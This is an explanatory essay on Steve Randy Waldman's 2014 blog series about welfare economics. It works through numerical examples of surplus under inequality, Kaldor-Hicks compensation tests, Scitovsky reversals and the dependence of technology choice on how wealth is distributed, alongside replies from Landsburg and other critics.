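# Steve Randy Waldman's essays on welfare economics and who gains from technological change

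## What were the essays about, and what is wrong with adding up surplus?

Welfare economics is the study of whether policies, markets and other arrangements make people better off. Its most familiar tool is the supply-and-demand diagram from first-year courses, where the area between the two curves represents the benefit that buyers and sellers get from trading. In 2014 Steve Randy Waldman, a computer programmer who writes about economics on the blog Interfluidity, argued that this area usually fails to measure benefit at all. Economists including Paul Krugman have cited the blog, and the essays draw almost entirely on standard theory. Waldman's larger claim is that nobody can tell whether a society has become better off without first settling who gets what. He applies this claim to prices and trade, and then to the choice and invention of technologies.

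The first post, Interfluidity's *Should markets clear?*, appeared on 14 May 2014 and drew a long and sometimes furious comment thread. Waldman thought that some commenters misunderstood the basic concepts, so on 30 May he began a primer, Interfluidity's *Welfare economics*, which grew to five parts. Parts 2, 3 and 4 followed in June and deal with hypothetical compensation, with production and technology, and with the theorems about ideal markets. Part 5, on what economists might do instead, had appeared by 7 July, when a reader linked to the whole set in MetaFilter's *Utility, welfare, and efficiency* (2014). Waldman (2014), in *Welfare economics*, then added a table of contents and called the May post the "prequel". In January 2016 he made a few small fixes to part 2 and added a footnote about a diagram.

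### Utility, welfare and the step between them

In part 1, on Interfluidity, utility is a number that records how a person ranks options. If someone reliably chooses a chocolate bar over a banana, an economist can assign 2 to the banana and either 3 or 300 to the chocolate. The prediction is the same because only the order matters. This kind of utility is ordinal. A cardinal number, such as a weight in kilograms, also shows how much more one thing has than another. Jeremy Bentham and the utilitarians who followed him thought of utility as cardinal, an amount of well-being that could in principle be added up across a population. Economists of the early twentieth century abandoned this idea and kept the rankings.

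Waldman doubts that this made the subject more scientific. Chemists put cardinal numbers on free energy, which nobody can see either, and heart rates or brain activity might conceivably predict choices better than rankings alone. He is agnostic on that point, though, and his argument depends only on the fact that ordinal numbers cannot be added. If a chocolate bar has the number 3 for one person and 300 for another, we can't tell from those numbers who should get the only bar in the shop.

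Welfare means how well off people are, in the sense that a policy adviser wants to increase. Waldman distinguishes it sharply from utility. Calling people utility maximisers describes their behaviour, and has about as much moral content as saying that nature abhors a vacuum. To get from "she chose the chocolate" to "the chocolate made her better off", one must also assume that what people choose is good for them. Waldman calls this assumption liberal, in the sense of John Locke and John Stuart Mill, and adds, "I am mostly a liberal myself". One can dispute it (the chocolate may be wrecking her health), and observing her choices will not settle the dispute. He is content to use the assumption, but he objects to economists who use it and then present their conclusions as free of values.

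Anyone who accepts the liberal premise can still recommend a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves someone better off and nobody worse off, without weighing one person against another. But very few policies qualify. Part 2 gives the example of free trade, which may bring a country more wine and more cloth but leave its skilled cloth-makers picking grapes for a lower wage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* also concludes that most changes in public policy hurt somebody, so the Pareto principle can't be used to judge them.

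So economics gives the adviser no way to tell whether moving a slice of bread from one person to another raises total welfare. As Waldman explains in part 1, the lack of a scientific case for redistribution is therefore not a case against it, though people sometimes treat it as one.

### What surplus measures, and for whom

Surplus seems to solve this problem because it measures everyone's gains and losses in dollars. A buyer's surplus is the most she would have paid minus what she did pay. In *Principles of Economics*, the Victorian economist Alfred Marshall calculated it for a man buying tea. The first pound of tea is worth at least 20 shillings to him, and the next six are worth at least 14, 10, 6, 4, 3 and 2. At 2 shillings a pound, he buys all seven for 14 shillings. He values them at 59 shillings or more, so his surplus is at least 45 shillings.

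A seller's surplus is the price received minus the least the seller would have accepted. For example, a small market might have three buyers who would pay up to $10, $8 and $6 for one item each, and three sellers who would accept no less than $3, $5 and $7. At a price of $6.50, two buyers and two sellers want to trade, so the market clears. The buyers' surplus is $3.50 plus $1.50, the sellers' is the same, and the total is $10. If a rule holds the price at $4, only one seller will sell. If the $10 buyer gets the item, her surplus is $6 and the seller's is $1, for a total of $7. The $3 reduction is called the deadweight loss. It is the surplus from the trade between the $8 buyer and the $5 seller, which no longer happens. The clearing price gives the largest total surplus, and this is the sense in which textbooks call markets efficient. Part 1 quotes Greg Mankiw, the author of a leading textbook,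 who teaches that the market equilibrium "maximizes total benefit to buyers and sellers".

The buyers as a group did better under the rule, with $6 instead of $5. The sellers lost more dollars than the buyers gained, but they may not have lost more welfare. Waldman's objection starts from this distinction.

1. For a single person, surplus and welfare rise and fall together. Marshall's tea drinker is better off with 45 shillings of surplus than with 30, given the liberal premise.
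2. A market demand curve strings together the bids of many different people, and its surplus is a sum over all of them.
3. Each bid measures how much a person wants the item compared with the other things that person's money could buy. The yardstick is the person's own money, and it is longer or shorter depending on how much of it there is.
4. So the sum mixes units. Interfluidity's *Archive for June 2014* (2014) has a comparison for this in part 4: it is like deciding that 12 feet plus 32 millimetres is longer than 2 miles, since 44 is more than 2.

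This would not have surprised Marshall, who remarks elsewhere in the *Principles of Economics* that a poor man will pay the same price as a rich man only if he expects more utility from the thing. Marshall adds that a clerk on £100 a year will walk to work through heavier rain than a better-paid clerk will.

After step 4, one can either refuse to compare different people's welfare or allow such comparisons, and adding up surplus is a problem either way. If one refuses, as Waldman mostly does in the later essays for the sake of argument, the total has no meaning as a measure of welfare. In the May post he allows comparisons, with the conventional assumption that people get similar but steadily declining welfare from each extra dollar. The total is then meaningful but wrong, because it counts a rich person's dollar as equal to a poor person's. A libertarian commenter on the May post objected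 that people are "incomparable", so Waldman had no business weighing their gains against each other. That may be right, but it doesn't justify adding up surplus, since adding a rich buyer's dollars to a poor buyer's is already a comparison.

### The joy ride and the hospital

Waldman's main example is road pricing. Only so many cars can get into Manhattan at once, so free access causes traffic jams. Many economists would charge a toll and raise it until traffic flows. Waldman grants that the case for this is very strong if people's needs differ and if willingness to pay is a good guide to the strength of those needs, but he questions the second condition. In a very unequal city, he warns on Interfluidity, a toll might keep a poor person from a life-saving trip to the hospital while a millionaire drives in for fun.

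Waldman gives no figures, but it is easy to supply some. One place is left on the bridge. A driver with $1,000,000 would pay up to $100 for a joy ride, and a patient with $1,000 would pay up to $60 to get to a hospital. Surplus favours the joy ride, by $40. Now suppose that welfare is the logarithm of wealth, a standard way of writing down the idea that a dollar matters less to people who have more of them. The value of a trip is then the welfare a person would give up by paying the most he or she is willing to pay:

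- joy ride: ln(1,000,000) − ln(999,900) = 0.0001
- hospital: ln(1,000) − ln(940) = 0.0619

The patient's gain is about 600 times the millionaire's.

The factor of 600 depends on the choice of curve. If we use the square root of wealth instead of the logarithm, the value of a dollar falls more slowly, and the patient's gain is about 19 times as large rather than 600. The direction of the result depends less on the curve. Under the logarithm, the patient has the stronger claim as soon as the other driver owns more than $1,667, so the story doesn't need a millionaire.

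Waldman's version is a bit weaker than this one. Somebody with $1,000 whose life depended on the trip would presumably pay all of it and easily outbid the joy rider. The toll would shut out a dying person only if that person had less money than the toll. Such people exist, but it is probably much more common for a fairly important trip to lose to a trivial one.

Another commenter objected that free roads also ration, by delay. The patient in a traffic jam is stuck behind the same limousines and delivery trucks that a toll might have cleared away, and the city could spend the toll money on whatever it thinks most valuable. This seems a fair objection to using the road pricing example to argue for free roads. Waldman's point about measurement still holds, because anyone comparing tolls with jams has to count what each does to the patient, and the surplus figures leave that out.

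### Landsburg's reply

The most serious objection came on the day of the first post, in a comment under it on Interfluidity. The commenter was almost certainly the economist Steven Landsburg. Other readers addressed him as "Steve Landsberg", and Landsburg had made the same argument, also with Bill Gates as the rich man, in *Efficiency Experts* (2010) on his blog, The Big Questions. He thought Waldman had mistaken the measure's purpose. Economists who add up surplus, he wrote, are looking for "forgone opportunities to make everyone better off", not trying to measure total utility.

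Suppose a policy costs Gates a dollar and gives a homeless mother of four 96 cents. Landsburg concedes that this may well raise total utility. But four cents are lost, and a better policy might take 99 cents from Gates and give the mother 97, which both would prefer. Economists can use the size of this deadweight loss to decide how hard to look for a better policy. A loss of forty cents on the dollar might justify the search, though a loss of four cents may not. The calculation uses dollars because, unlike utility, they can be transferred from one person to another.

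In a starker example from 2010, Gates values his loud night-time music at $10,000, and his neighbour values sleep at $25. Landsburg says outright that nobody sane thinks these numbers measure enjoyment; they mostly show that Gates is rich. They also show that silencing him passes up a deal that would benefit both, in which he keeps the music and pays the neighbour, say, $5,000.

The reply saves much of the case for adding up surplus, as the bridge example shows. Suppose the city gives the last place to the patient and forbids resale. With logarithmic welfare, the patient would give up the trip for anything over about $64, and the millionaire would pay up to $100, so both would prefer to trade the place for $80. The ban wastes a real opportunity, which the $40 gap in surplus correctly indicated. Concluding that the patient should make the trip because the patient gains 600 times as much would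 miss this opportunity.

But the patient has to receive the $80. If it goes to the city as a toll, and the city spends it on something else, the patient has neither the trip nor the money. Landsburg's argument is about what one should go looking for, and it gives no ranking of the policies actually on the table when the search comes up empty. (Some economists hold that the mere possibility of payment is enough for a ranking, which is the compensation test of part 2.)

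The signal can also be false. Suppose the patient has only $60 and is certain to die without treatment. The patient bids $60, the joy rider bids $100, and the arithmetic again shows a $40 loss if the patient gets the place. But this time no bargain is possible, because a patient who had the place would refuse $100, or even $1,000, for it. The bid was $60 only because the patient had no more money. Part 4 on Interfluidity illustrates this with an auction, where a losing bidder who is paid far more than their bid may offer back the whole payment, plus the original bid, to get the item. Landsburg claims only that deadweight loss is a "rough but useful guide", and for small sums the claim looks safe, since $60 and $64 are close. It fails when the stakes are large compared with what a person has.

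Economists may not use surplus as modestly as Landsburg describes. The health economist Uwe Reinhardt, whose column had provoked the 2010 post, quoted Landsburg's own textbook in the comments. It says of a policy by which Jack gains $10 and Jill loses $5: "social gains increase by $5, so the ...". Reinhardt would tell a town council only what Jack gains and what Jill loses, without adding the flattering word "efficient". Landsburg answered that the line only illustrates what the efficiency criterion declares good, that students must also learn it is one criterion among several, and that no economist follows it all the time. The two men largely agree on the principle, but Reinhardt seems to be more accurate about how economists work in practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, practitioners of cost-benefit analysis still commonly add up willingness to pay, despite decades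 of criticism from specialists, and criteria of this kind typically favour the rich.

### When adding up surplus is sound

Waldman keeps the diagrams despite these criticisms, and part 5, the last of Interfluidity's *Welfare economics*, gives the conditions under which they work. People must have similar wealth. An extra dollar must be worth about the same to people with the same wealth, though they may want to spend it on different things. The purchases must also be small compared with their budgets. A correction of 8 July added that the rest depends on a value judgement, since one must agree to treat each person's utility from wealth as an amount of welfare that can be summed.

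If both drivers in the bridge example have $50,000 and their bids stay the same, the $100 trip is worth 0.00200 in logarithmic welfare and the $60 trip is worth 0.00120. The ratio of the gains is 1.67, the same as the ratio of the bids, so comparing surplus correctly shows which driver gains more and by what ratio.

The condition about small purchases matters even when people have equal wealth. If one person with $50,000 would pay $40,000 for an operation, and two others with the same wealth would each pay $20,000 for something else, the surplus is $40,000 either way. But when welfare is measured as the logarithm of wealth, the operation is worth 1.61 and the other two purchases together are worth 1.02, because the last dollars a person gives up hurt more than the first. The second condition fails, for instance, when one of two people with equal savings has a chronic illness that uses up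 most of the money.

Waldman calls a world that meets these conditions a middle-class society, and he says introductory courses teach "the economics of a middle class society" without telling students so. In such a society, most people could afford most of what is on sale, and when one person outbids another, it is usually because she wants the thing more. The textbook conclusions then hold approximately. They grow gradually less reliable as wealth becomes more unequal, but the diagram looks the same, so he wants the caveat taught with it.

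Some courses do eventually teach it. In an introductory course from autumn 2023 on MIT OpenCourseWare, the lecturer opens the class on inequality by telling students that they have so far considered only "the social welfare of total efficiency". In a public finance lecture from the following year, also on MIT OpenCourseWare, the lecturer explains that the next dollar means less to Bill Gates than to anyone in the room.

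## Can hypothetical compensation rank policies without asking who gains?

Landsburg treats a possible payment from winners to losers as a reason to look for a better policy. In the late 1930s, Harold Hotelling, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks wanted to use the possibility of such a payment to judge whether a change was an improvement. Under the compensation test, usually called the Kaldor-Hicks test, a change is an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still gain, even if they never pay. In Part 2 of his Interfluidity series, Waldman argues that the test can't rank policies, even by its own standard.

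### What the test was for

Economists had by then stopped adding up utilities, so they seemed unqualified to judge any change that hurt somebody. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, compared the problem to taking a temperature with many thermometers, all working on different principles. An economist could bring his own thermometer, but that was "the way of the prophet and the social reformer". He could average the readings, but he had no reason to prefer one set of weights to another. Or he could keep quiet about policy, which Hicks thought would lead to "the euthanasia of our science".

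The economist Allan Feldman, in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, quotes Kaldor's argument about the Corn Laws, Britain's tariffs on imported grain. Their repeal in 1846 hurt landowners and helped everyone who ate bread. Kaldor held that an economist need only show that the country could compensate the landowners fully and have something left over. Whether it should pay them was "a political question".

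Waldman's free-trade case works the same way. Without trade, a country makes 50 bottles of wine and 40 bolts of cloth. If it opens its borders, specialises in wine and trades some of it for cloth, it ends up with 60 bottles and 50 bolts. But the cloth-makers, now picking grapes, end up with less of both goods. Suppose they go from 20 bottles and 20 bolts to 10 and 12, while everyone else goes from 30 and 20 to 50 and 38. The winners could fully compensate the cloth-makers with 10 bottles and 8 bolts and still be 10 bottles and 10 bolts ahead. Free trade therefore passes the test, even if the winners never hand anything over.

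Under this division of labour, economists would identify the policies that increase output, which anyone can count, and politicians would decide who gets it. Waldman takes the argument seriously, though it makes him queasy. He compares the economist to a surgeon who cuts open a screaming patient and blames the anaesthetist for oversleeping. He credits only Hotelling with admitting that bad politics might be a reason for economists to change their advice.

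That is a little unfair to Hicks. He did call compensation a question of distribution, but he also complained that economic progress had "accumulated a roll of victims". He asked economists to judge each reform together with some practical way of compensating the losers, and to count any output lost through the compensation itself. He expected them to reject many reforms with small gains as a result.

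### Wine, bourbon and a reversal

Free trade in this example is an easy case, because the country gets more of everything. Most policies bring more of one thing and less of another, and for these Waldman turns to an argument that Tibor Scitovsky published in 1941.

Waldman imagines an economy of two people, named after Kaldor and Hicks. Kaldor makes wine and Hicks distils bourbon, but each is sick of his own product and would rather drink the other's. A proposed rezoning would turn cornfields into vineyards. It would help Kaldor's business and hurt Hicks, who would have to sell his land cheaply.

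Waldman tells the story using curves without numbers, so we add our own. Let Kaldor's utility be wine + 2 × bourbon, and Hicks's be 2 × wine + bourbon. These utilities are ordinal, and we never add one man's to the other's.

| | Total stock | Kaldor gets | Hicks gets | Utilities (Kaldor, Hicks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before rezoning | 10 wine, 20 bourbon | 10 bourbon | 10 wine, 10 bourbon | 20, 30 |
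| After rezoning | 20 wine, 10 bourbon | 10 wine, 10 bourbon | 10 wine | 30, 20 |
| After rezoning, with compensation | 20 wine, 10 bourbon | 2 wine, 10 bourbon | 18 wine | 22, 36 |
| Rezoning undone, with compensation | 10 wine, 20 bourbon | 16 bourbon | 10 wine, 4 bourbon | 32, 24 |

Rezoning takes the pair from (20, 30) to (30, 20). Kaldor could then give Hicks 8 bottles of wine, bringing them to (22, 36), which both prefer to (20, 30), so the rezoning passes the compensation test. But undoing it passes too. From (20, 30), Hicks could give Kaldor 6 bottles of bourbon, bringing them to (32, 24), which both prefer to (30, 20). This is a Scitovsky reversal. Waldman jokes that the zoning authority could eliminate scarcity by rezoning the land back and forth, since each change counts as a gain in efficiency.

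The reversal happens because the two utility possibilities curves cross. Each curve shows, for one stock of drink, the most utility Hicks can have at each level of Kaldor's. If Kaldor owned everything, he would get 50 from the old stock and 40 from the new, which has less bourbon. If Hicks owned everything, he would get 40 from the old stock and 50 from the new. The curves cross where each man has 26⅔. When Kaldor has less than that, the new stock can give both men more utility, and when he has more, the old stock can. Rezoning moves the two men from one side of the crossing point to the other, so whichever stock they have, the other is better. Which stock counts as larger therefore depends on who will drink it.

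### Scitovsky's double test

Scitovsky proposed fixing this by approving a change only if compensation could make it good for everyone and the same isn't true of the reverse change. This test gives no verdict on our rezoning, but it avoids an absurd result.

The verdict now depends on what each man has after the rezoning. If Kaldor ends up with between 20 and 25, neither man loses. If he ends up with between 25 and 26⅔, Hicks loses a little but the change still passes. Above 26⅔, there is no verdict. The change also passes if Kaldor goes from 10 bottles of bourbon to 5 and Hicks gets everything else.

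The double test rules out a reversal between two options, but it still allows loops among several. Here are four options for the same pair:

| Option | Total stock | Kaldor gets | Hicks gets | Utilities | Possible with the next option's stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 wine, 18 bourbon | 8 bourbon | 12 wine, 10 bourbon | 16, 34 | 20, 40 |
| B | 20 wine, 10 bourbon | 4 wine, 10 bourbon | 16 wine | 24, 32 | 25, 34 |
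| C | 18 wine, 12 bourbon | 10 wine, 12 bourbon | 8 wine | 34, 16 | 40, 20 |
| D | 10 wine, 20 bourbon | 16 bourbon | 10 wine, 4 bourbon | 32, 24 | 34, 25 (A's stock) |

Each step passes the ordinary test, because the last column is better for both men than the column before it. No step passes in reverse. Going back from B to A, for example, A's stock could give Hicks at most 30 if Kaldor kept his 24, and Hicks already has 32. The corresponding figures are 12 against 16 going back from C to B, 20 against 24 from D to C, and 32 against 34 from A to D. So B beats A, C beats B, D beats C, and A beats D. This loop is possible because each comparison uses a different distribution, and the option that wins at one distribution may not win at the next. Waldman draws a loop with only three options, which requires two of the curves to cross more than once.

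Feldman reports that Paul Samuelson's remedy was to compare whole curves instead of single points. One situation counts as better than another only if its curve lies entirely outside the other's. This never produces a loop, but it can't rank the rezoning.

Kenneth Arrow started from the same problem. Interfluidity quotes a note Arrow circulated at the RAND Corporation, in which he calls the compensation test the only concrete proposal for a social welfare function built on ordinal utilities, cites Scitovsky's reversal against it, and sets out to show "that this phenomenon is very general". The note was the first draft of Arrow's impossibility theorem. According to the theorem, when there are three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent social ranking while meeting a few mild conditions, one of which is that no single person's preferences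 always decide the result.

### When the test works

The test gives a consistent answer when a change brings more of some goods and less of none, as in the trade example. The new curve then lies entirely outside the old one. But passing the test doesn't mean that anybody gains. Lozada (2021), in a rough draft, proves that such a change passes even if everyone ends up worse off. For instance, the original stock of 10 wine and 20 bourbon might grow to 11 and 21, with Kaldor getting all the wine and 4 bottles of bourbon, and Hicks getting the other 17. Their utilities would fall from (20, 30) to (19, 17). The change still passes because another division of the larger stock would leave both better off than before.

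Restricting people's tastes also works. If Hicks shared Kaldor's preference for bourbon, every bottle would be worth the same to both men, and the curves would be parallel lines with totals of 50 and 40. The old stock would rank higher under any distribution. In general, people must have the same tastes and divide their spending in the same proportions whether they are rich or poor. Without the second condition, the curves can still cross, and Waldman gives a simpler example in part 3.

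Graaff (1989), in *Kaldor on Welfare*, defends Kaldor's test as a test of efficiency, but says that to avoid contradictions, one should check whether compensation is possible in an imaginary economy that can produce less than the real one. Presumably, policies with smaller gains would then fail the test. Waldman instead avoids contradictions by settling the distribution first. Once we know how Kaldor and Hicks are to share what there is, we can choose whichever curve is further out at that point.

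### Are the failures rare?

*Scitovsky reversals and practical benefit-cost analysis* notes that lawyers and philosophers have used reversals to question cost-benefit analysis in general, so it matters how often reversals occur. Waldman denies that they are "rare, pathological cases" and thinks they become more likely as the number of people and goods grows.

Crossing curves are probably very common, because a modern economy makes millions of goods and almost any policy reduces the output of some of them. But a reversal also requires the policy to move people from one side of the crossing to the other. If our rezoning had taken the pair only from (20, 30) to (24, 32), it would have passed the test and undoing it would have failed. A small project hardly changes relative prices, so a reversal is likely only if the gains and losses are nearly equal.

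Feldman describes an inconsistency that seems to favour Waldman, but it comes from measuring compensation in money rather than goods. In practice, instead of imagining transfers of bottles, economists add up the most money each winner could give up after the change without being worse off than before, then subtract what each loser would need as compensation. Robin Boadway showed in 1974 that this total can be positive both for a change and for undoing it. Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson later found that this generally happens between two efficient outcomes if relative prices change and people switch to the cheaper goods. Feldman calls the inconsistency "the rule, not the exception". In Boadway's example, though, the total stock of goods never changes, and neither outcome beats the other when the compensation is in goods.

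So Waldman seems right that economists can seldom rank policies independently of distribution, but it doesn't follow that most rankings would reverse once the policy was enacted. Even a ranking that never reverses may depend on distribution. Suppose Hicks is rich and the pair start at (10, 35). Rezoning can pass the test, and undoing it can fail. If Kaldor is rich instead and they start at (40, 20), rezoning fails. Each result is stable, but the two are opposite, and the only difference is who was rich at the start.

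### Landsburg on small stakes

Four years before Waldman's essays, Landsburg discussed a reversal with the same cause as in the example of the dying patient at the bridge. In The Big Questions' *Efficiency* (2010), Bill Gates has a bottle of water in the desert that he values at $10,000, and Fred, who is dying of thirst, has $100. Going by what each would pay, Gates should keep the water. But if Fred snatches it, he won't sell it for less than $50,000, so he should keep it. Landsburg admits that the efficiency criterion here "flirts with incoherence".

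His defence is that most policies, even some that involve risks to life, have small stakes compared with people's incomes. Suppose a guard rail costs $10 million and will save one life among a million people. Each person pays $10 for a one-in-a-million chance of being the one saved. The rail is worth building if the typical person would pay $15 for that chance, but not if they would pay only $5.

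This defence of the criterion works well for guard rails but much less well for free trade, where the average stake may be small but the cloth-maker's is large. A commenter called Harold imagined a canyon with a rich side, whose residents would each pay $15 for a rail, and a poor side, whose residents would each pay $5. Building only on the rich side makes sense if the poor side gets its $10 million for something it prefers, such as a bus station. Landsburg called this "particularly well put". But Harold added that in practice the poor side might get neither the rail nor the bus station.

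A commenter on The Big Questions offered another defence of the compensation test, crediting a textbook by the economist David Friedman. If a government adopts every change that passes the test, each person will win some and lose some, and most people should come out ahead. That is plausible when the losses are small and scattered, but cheaper wine may do little to make up for a cloth-maker's lost trade. People with little money to bid with may also keep losing.

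### Can one separate efficiency from distribution at all?

Ellerman (2014), in *On a fallacy in the Kaldor–Hicks efficiency–equity analysis*, objects to the test even where no curves cross. The paper appeared in February 2014, before Waldman's essays. It discusses Friedman's example in which Mary values her apple at 50 cents, John values it at a dollar, and she sells it to him for 75 cents. Measured in dollars, moving the apple creates 50 cents of value, while moving the money only changes the distribution.

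Ellerman then measures the same sale in apples. The 75 cents is worth three-quarters of an apple to John and one and a half apples to Mary, so moving the money to Mary creates three-quarters of an apple in value. Moving the apple creates no value, because an apple is worth one apple to everybody. The money transfer is now the "efficiency" half of the sale, and the apple transfer is the "distribution" half. An economist who recommends only the efficient half would give John the apple for nothing when measuring in money, but give Mary the money for nothing when measuring in apples.

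Scitovsky's argument doesn't show this problem, which is a real one for anyone who recommends half of a bargain. Ellerman says it applies in every case, which seems too strong. Mary and John value an apple differently. But if both already bought apples at the same market price, they would trade a few cents for a bit of apple at the same rate, and the choice of unit wouldn't matter for small changes.

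Glick and Lozada (2021), in *The Erroneous Foundations of Law and Economics*, criticise the school of legal thought that wants judges to maximise efficiency, not Waldman's essays. A lawsuit nearly always has a loser, so the school's scholars can't rely on Pareto improvements and turn to hypothetical compensation. Buying a car from a dealer benefits both sides. If the state took the car and gave it to a customer who would have paid enough, that would also pass the hypothetical compensation test (leaving aside the effect on future incentives). In another example, rich drivers and poor pedestrians both want the right of way at a crossing, and a judge gives it to the drivers because they could have bought it.

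Glick and Lozada make the same complaint about how the test is applied to free trade. Removing trade barriers and compensating the losers would together be a Pareto improvement, but removing the barriers passes the test even if nobody is compensated. They also suggest that this reasoning explains American trade policy from the 1980s to 2016 and, through that policy, deindustrialisation and "deaths of despair". Their objection to the test doesn't depend on that much larger historical claim.

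### Did anyone owe the cloth-makers anything?

Nicholas Weininger, commenting under part 4 on Interfluidity, rejected the whole discussion of compensation. He argued that the cloth-makers' loss should not count, because they never had a right to their customers. He compared telling people they may not buy foreign cloth to telling someone whom she may not date. In his view, markets matter morally because they rest on individual consent.

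Another commenter, Mike Huben, replied that property itself rests on coercion, since not everyone consents to the rules. Steve Roth pointed out that people choose only from the options open to them, which depend on how much money they have. A commenter called Eric D thought buying cloth from a distant stranger was far too thin a relationship to compare with a romance.

Weininger may still be right that customers are free to leave. Many people who support compensation would agree, and would pay the cloth-makers out of taxes because they are now poor. But his principle is no defense of the compensation test. If the cloth-makers' loss doesn't matter, there is no reason to ask whether anyone could compensate them for it. The principle also seems to forbid the rezoning, however much Kaldor could afford to pay Hicks, because it stops Hicks from using his land as he likes.

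Hicks had considered a milder version of this view in 1939, that losers deserve no compensation because they should have allowed for the risk. He thought this argument was probably decisive when an invention caused the loss. But he warned that economists would seriously weaken the case for pursuing efficiency in other ways if they always treated it as decisive.

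## Can new technology come first and its gains be shared out afterwards?

In parts 3 and 4 of his series, Waldman argues against first adopting whichever technology produces most and then having politicians share out the proceeds, because nobody can tell which technology produces most without knowing who will be buying. Kaldor's division of labour between economists and politicians suggests that order.

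### Bread and swimming pools

In part 3 of his series on Interfluidity, Waldman uses "technology" to mean an arrangement of productive resources, so an economy can switch technologies without inventing anything. His example economy makes only bread and swimming pools, and a technology there is a certain number of people and machines baking and a certain number mining and mixing the materials for concrete. Some arrangements are wasteful, because a different one would yield more of both goods. The rest lie along a frontier where more bread means fewer pools, and we can't tell which point on it is best by counting goods.

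In a market, no planner chooses the mix of bread and pools. It depends on what people buy, which depends on their wealth. Everyone in this economy has the same tastes, wanting bread while they are hungry and pools once they are full. A lot of resources therefore go into pools if a few people hold most of the wealth, while most resources go into bread if wealth is spread evenly.

Waldman again uses diagrams without numbers, so here is a numerical example. An economy has 20 units of resources, and each unit makes one loaf or one pool. Hicks owns 18 units and Kaldor owns 2. Each man gets a utility of 2 from each of his first 10 loaves, nothing from further loaves, and 1 from each pool. Loaves and pools cost the same to make, so they sell for the same price. Hicks buys 10 loaves and 8 pools, for a utility of 28, and Kaldor buys 2 loaves, for a utility of 4. The economy therefore makes 12 loaves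 and 8 pools. If each man had owned 10 units instead, both would have spent everything on bread. The economy would have made 20 loaves and no pools, and each man would have had a utility of 20.

Neither technology is better at every distribution. However much bread Hicks gets, his utility can't rise above 20, so the all-bread economy can't make up for the loss of his pools. But no division of 12 loaves and 8 pools gives both men 20. So the two utility possibilities curves cross, as they did for wine and bourbon, though the men now have the same tastes. The crossing requires only that people buy different things as they get richer, as they obviously do.

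### Why a hungry man might want a pool

Waldman then claims that if the distribution of wealth stays fixed, the choice of technology is "always unanimous". When wealth is very unequal, even the poor prefer the economy that builds more pools.

To see why, suppose the economy makes only bread, and Hicks still has nine-tenths of everything. Kaldor gets 2 loaves. Hicks gets 18 and has no use for 8 of them. Kaldor wants those 8, but he has only bread to offer in return, so they don't trade.

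If one unit of resources now makes a pool instead of a loaf, Kaldor's tenth of everything is 1.9 loaves and a tenth of the pool. Hicks has 7.1 loaves he doesn't want, and he wants the rest of the pool. At the price that clears the market, Kaldor swaps his share of the pool for all 7.1 loaves and ends up with 9. His utility rises from 4 to 18, and Hicks's rises from 20 to 21. Waldman writes that "the poor are in the business of maximizing their crumbs", and here Kaldor, the poor man, eats more than four times as much bread even though the economy makes less of it.

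This mechanism works, but "always" is too strong. Kaldor spends his money on bread, which is cheaper when pools are scarce, so he wants one pool but not eight. When the economy makes 12 loaves and 8 pools, as the market would at these shares, Hicks has hardly any bread to spare, so Kaldor ends up with 2 loaves again. Hicks prefers eight pools to one, since they give him 28 instead of 21. The two men therefore disagree about the technology even though their shares of wealth haven't changed.

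Waldman gets unanimity because he draws a distribution as a straight line outward from the corner of the diagram. Along such a line, the ratio between the two men's utilities is fixed, so a point further out is better for both. But a fixed share of money doesn't guarantee a fixed ratio of utilities once prices change. His main conclusion, that the best technology depends on the distribution, doesn't need unanimity.

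### What the welfare theorems promise

Economists often cite the two welfare theorems as a reason to treat efficiency and distribution separately. The theorems describe ideal markets, in which people are fully informed, firms compete, and nobody's choices affect bystanders. According to the first, trade at market prices leads to a Pareto efficient outcome. According to the second, trade can reach any such outcome if people start with a suitable distribution of money.

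The first theorem is weaker than it seems, because it guarantees only Pareto efficiency. In part 4 of his Interfluidity series, Waldman points out that a dictatorship is usually Pareto efficient too, since any change that helps someone else would take something from the dictator. A country could reach an efficient outcome by holding a lottery and giving the winner everything. An efficient outcome may also be worse for some people than an inefficient one, and then the Pareto principle can't rank the two.

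The second theorem is a better argument for markets. A planner who wanted Kaldor and Hicks to be equally well off would have to find out what each man likes, choose the right mix of goods and hand them out correctly. Waldman agrees with Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek, two economists who criticised central planning, that no planner could do this for a real economy. According to the theorem, the government can instead move money from Hicks to Kaldor and let them trade, and prices will then lead firms to the right technology.

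Waldman argues that distribution has to be settled first, because in the second welfare theorem money is redistributed before anyone trades. He compares this to posting a letter, where the sender can choose any address but has to write it before posting. Many people instead conclude from the theorem that distribution can wait, since the market will work with any distribution.

He adds that the theorems don't support people who want the market itself to decide the distribution of money, because the theorems take that distribution as given and describe the goods that result. The free market may still be the right way to decide who is rich, but that requires a separate argument.

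### The cost of sharing late

If society wants the two men to be equal, it can either equalise their wealth before they trade or share out the goods afterwards.

| | Output | Who gets what | Utilities (Kaldor, Hicks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 12 loaves, 8 pools | Kaldor 2 loaves; Hicks 10 loaves, 8 pools | 4, 28 |
| Trade first, then share equally | 12 loaves, 8 pools | 6 loaves, 4 pools each | 16, 16 |
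| Equal wealth first, then trade | 20 loaves | 10 loaves each | 20, 20 |

Sharing the gains late leaves each man 4 worse off, for two reasons given in Part 4. First, a government that hands out goods has to guess who wants what, just as a planner does. Second, even if it guesses perfectly, it can only share out what the economy has already made, and 8 units of resources have gone into pools. If the government gives people money instead of goods, they can solve the first problem by trading, but the resources will still have been used on pools.

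Waldman exaggerates when he says that markets without a prior distribution will do the wrong thing "irreversibly and irredeemably". Late sharing raises Kaldor's utility from 4 to 16, three-quarters of the way to the 20 he could have had. Kaldor would be foolish to prefer no sharing, even though that outcome is efficient and the one with late sharing is not.

The loss also depends on assuming that production can't adjust after the transfer. Suppose instead that the economy has 20 new units of resources every year, and the government permanently equalises wealth at the end of the first year. Both men now want more bread than there is, so the price of a loaf rises to two pools. A loaf still takes no more resources to make than a pool, so firms switch to baking, and in the second year the economy makes 20 loaves. Each man loses 4 in the first year and nothing after that. The loss lasts longer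 if resources are hard to move, as when a concrete plant can't be turned into a bakery.

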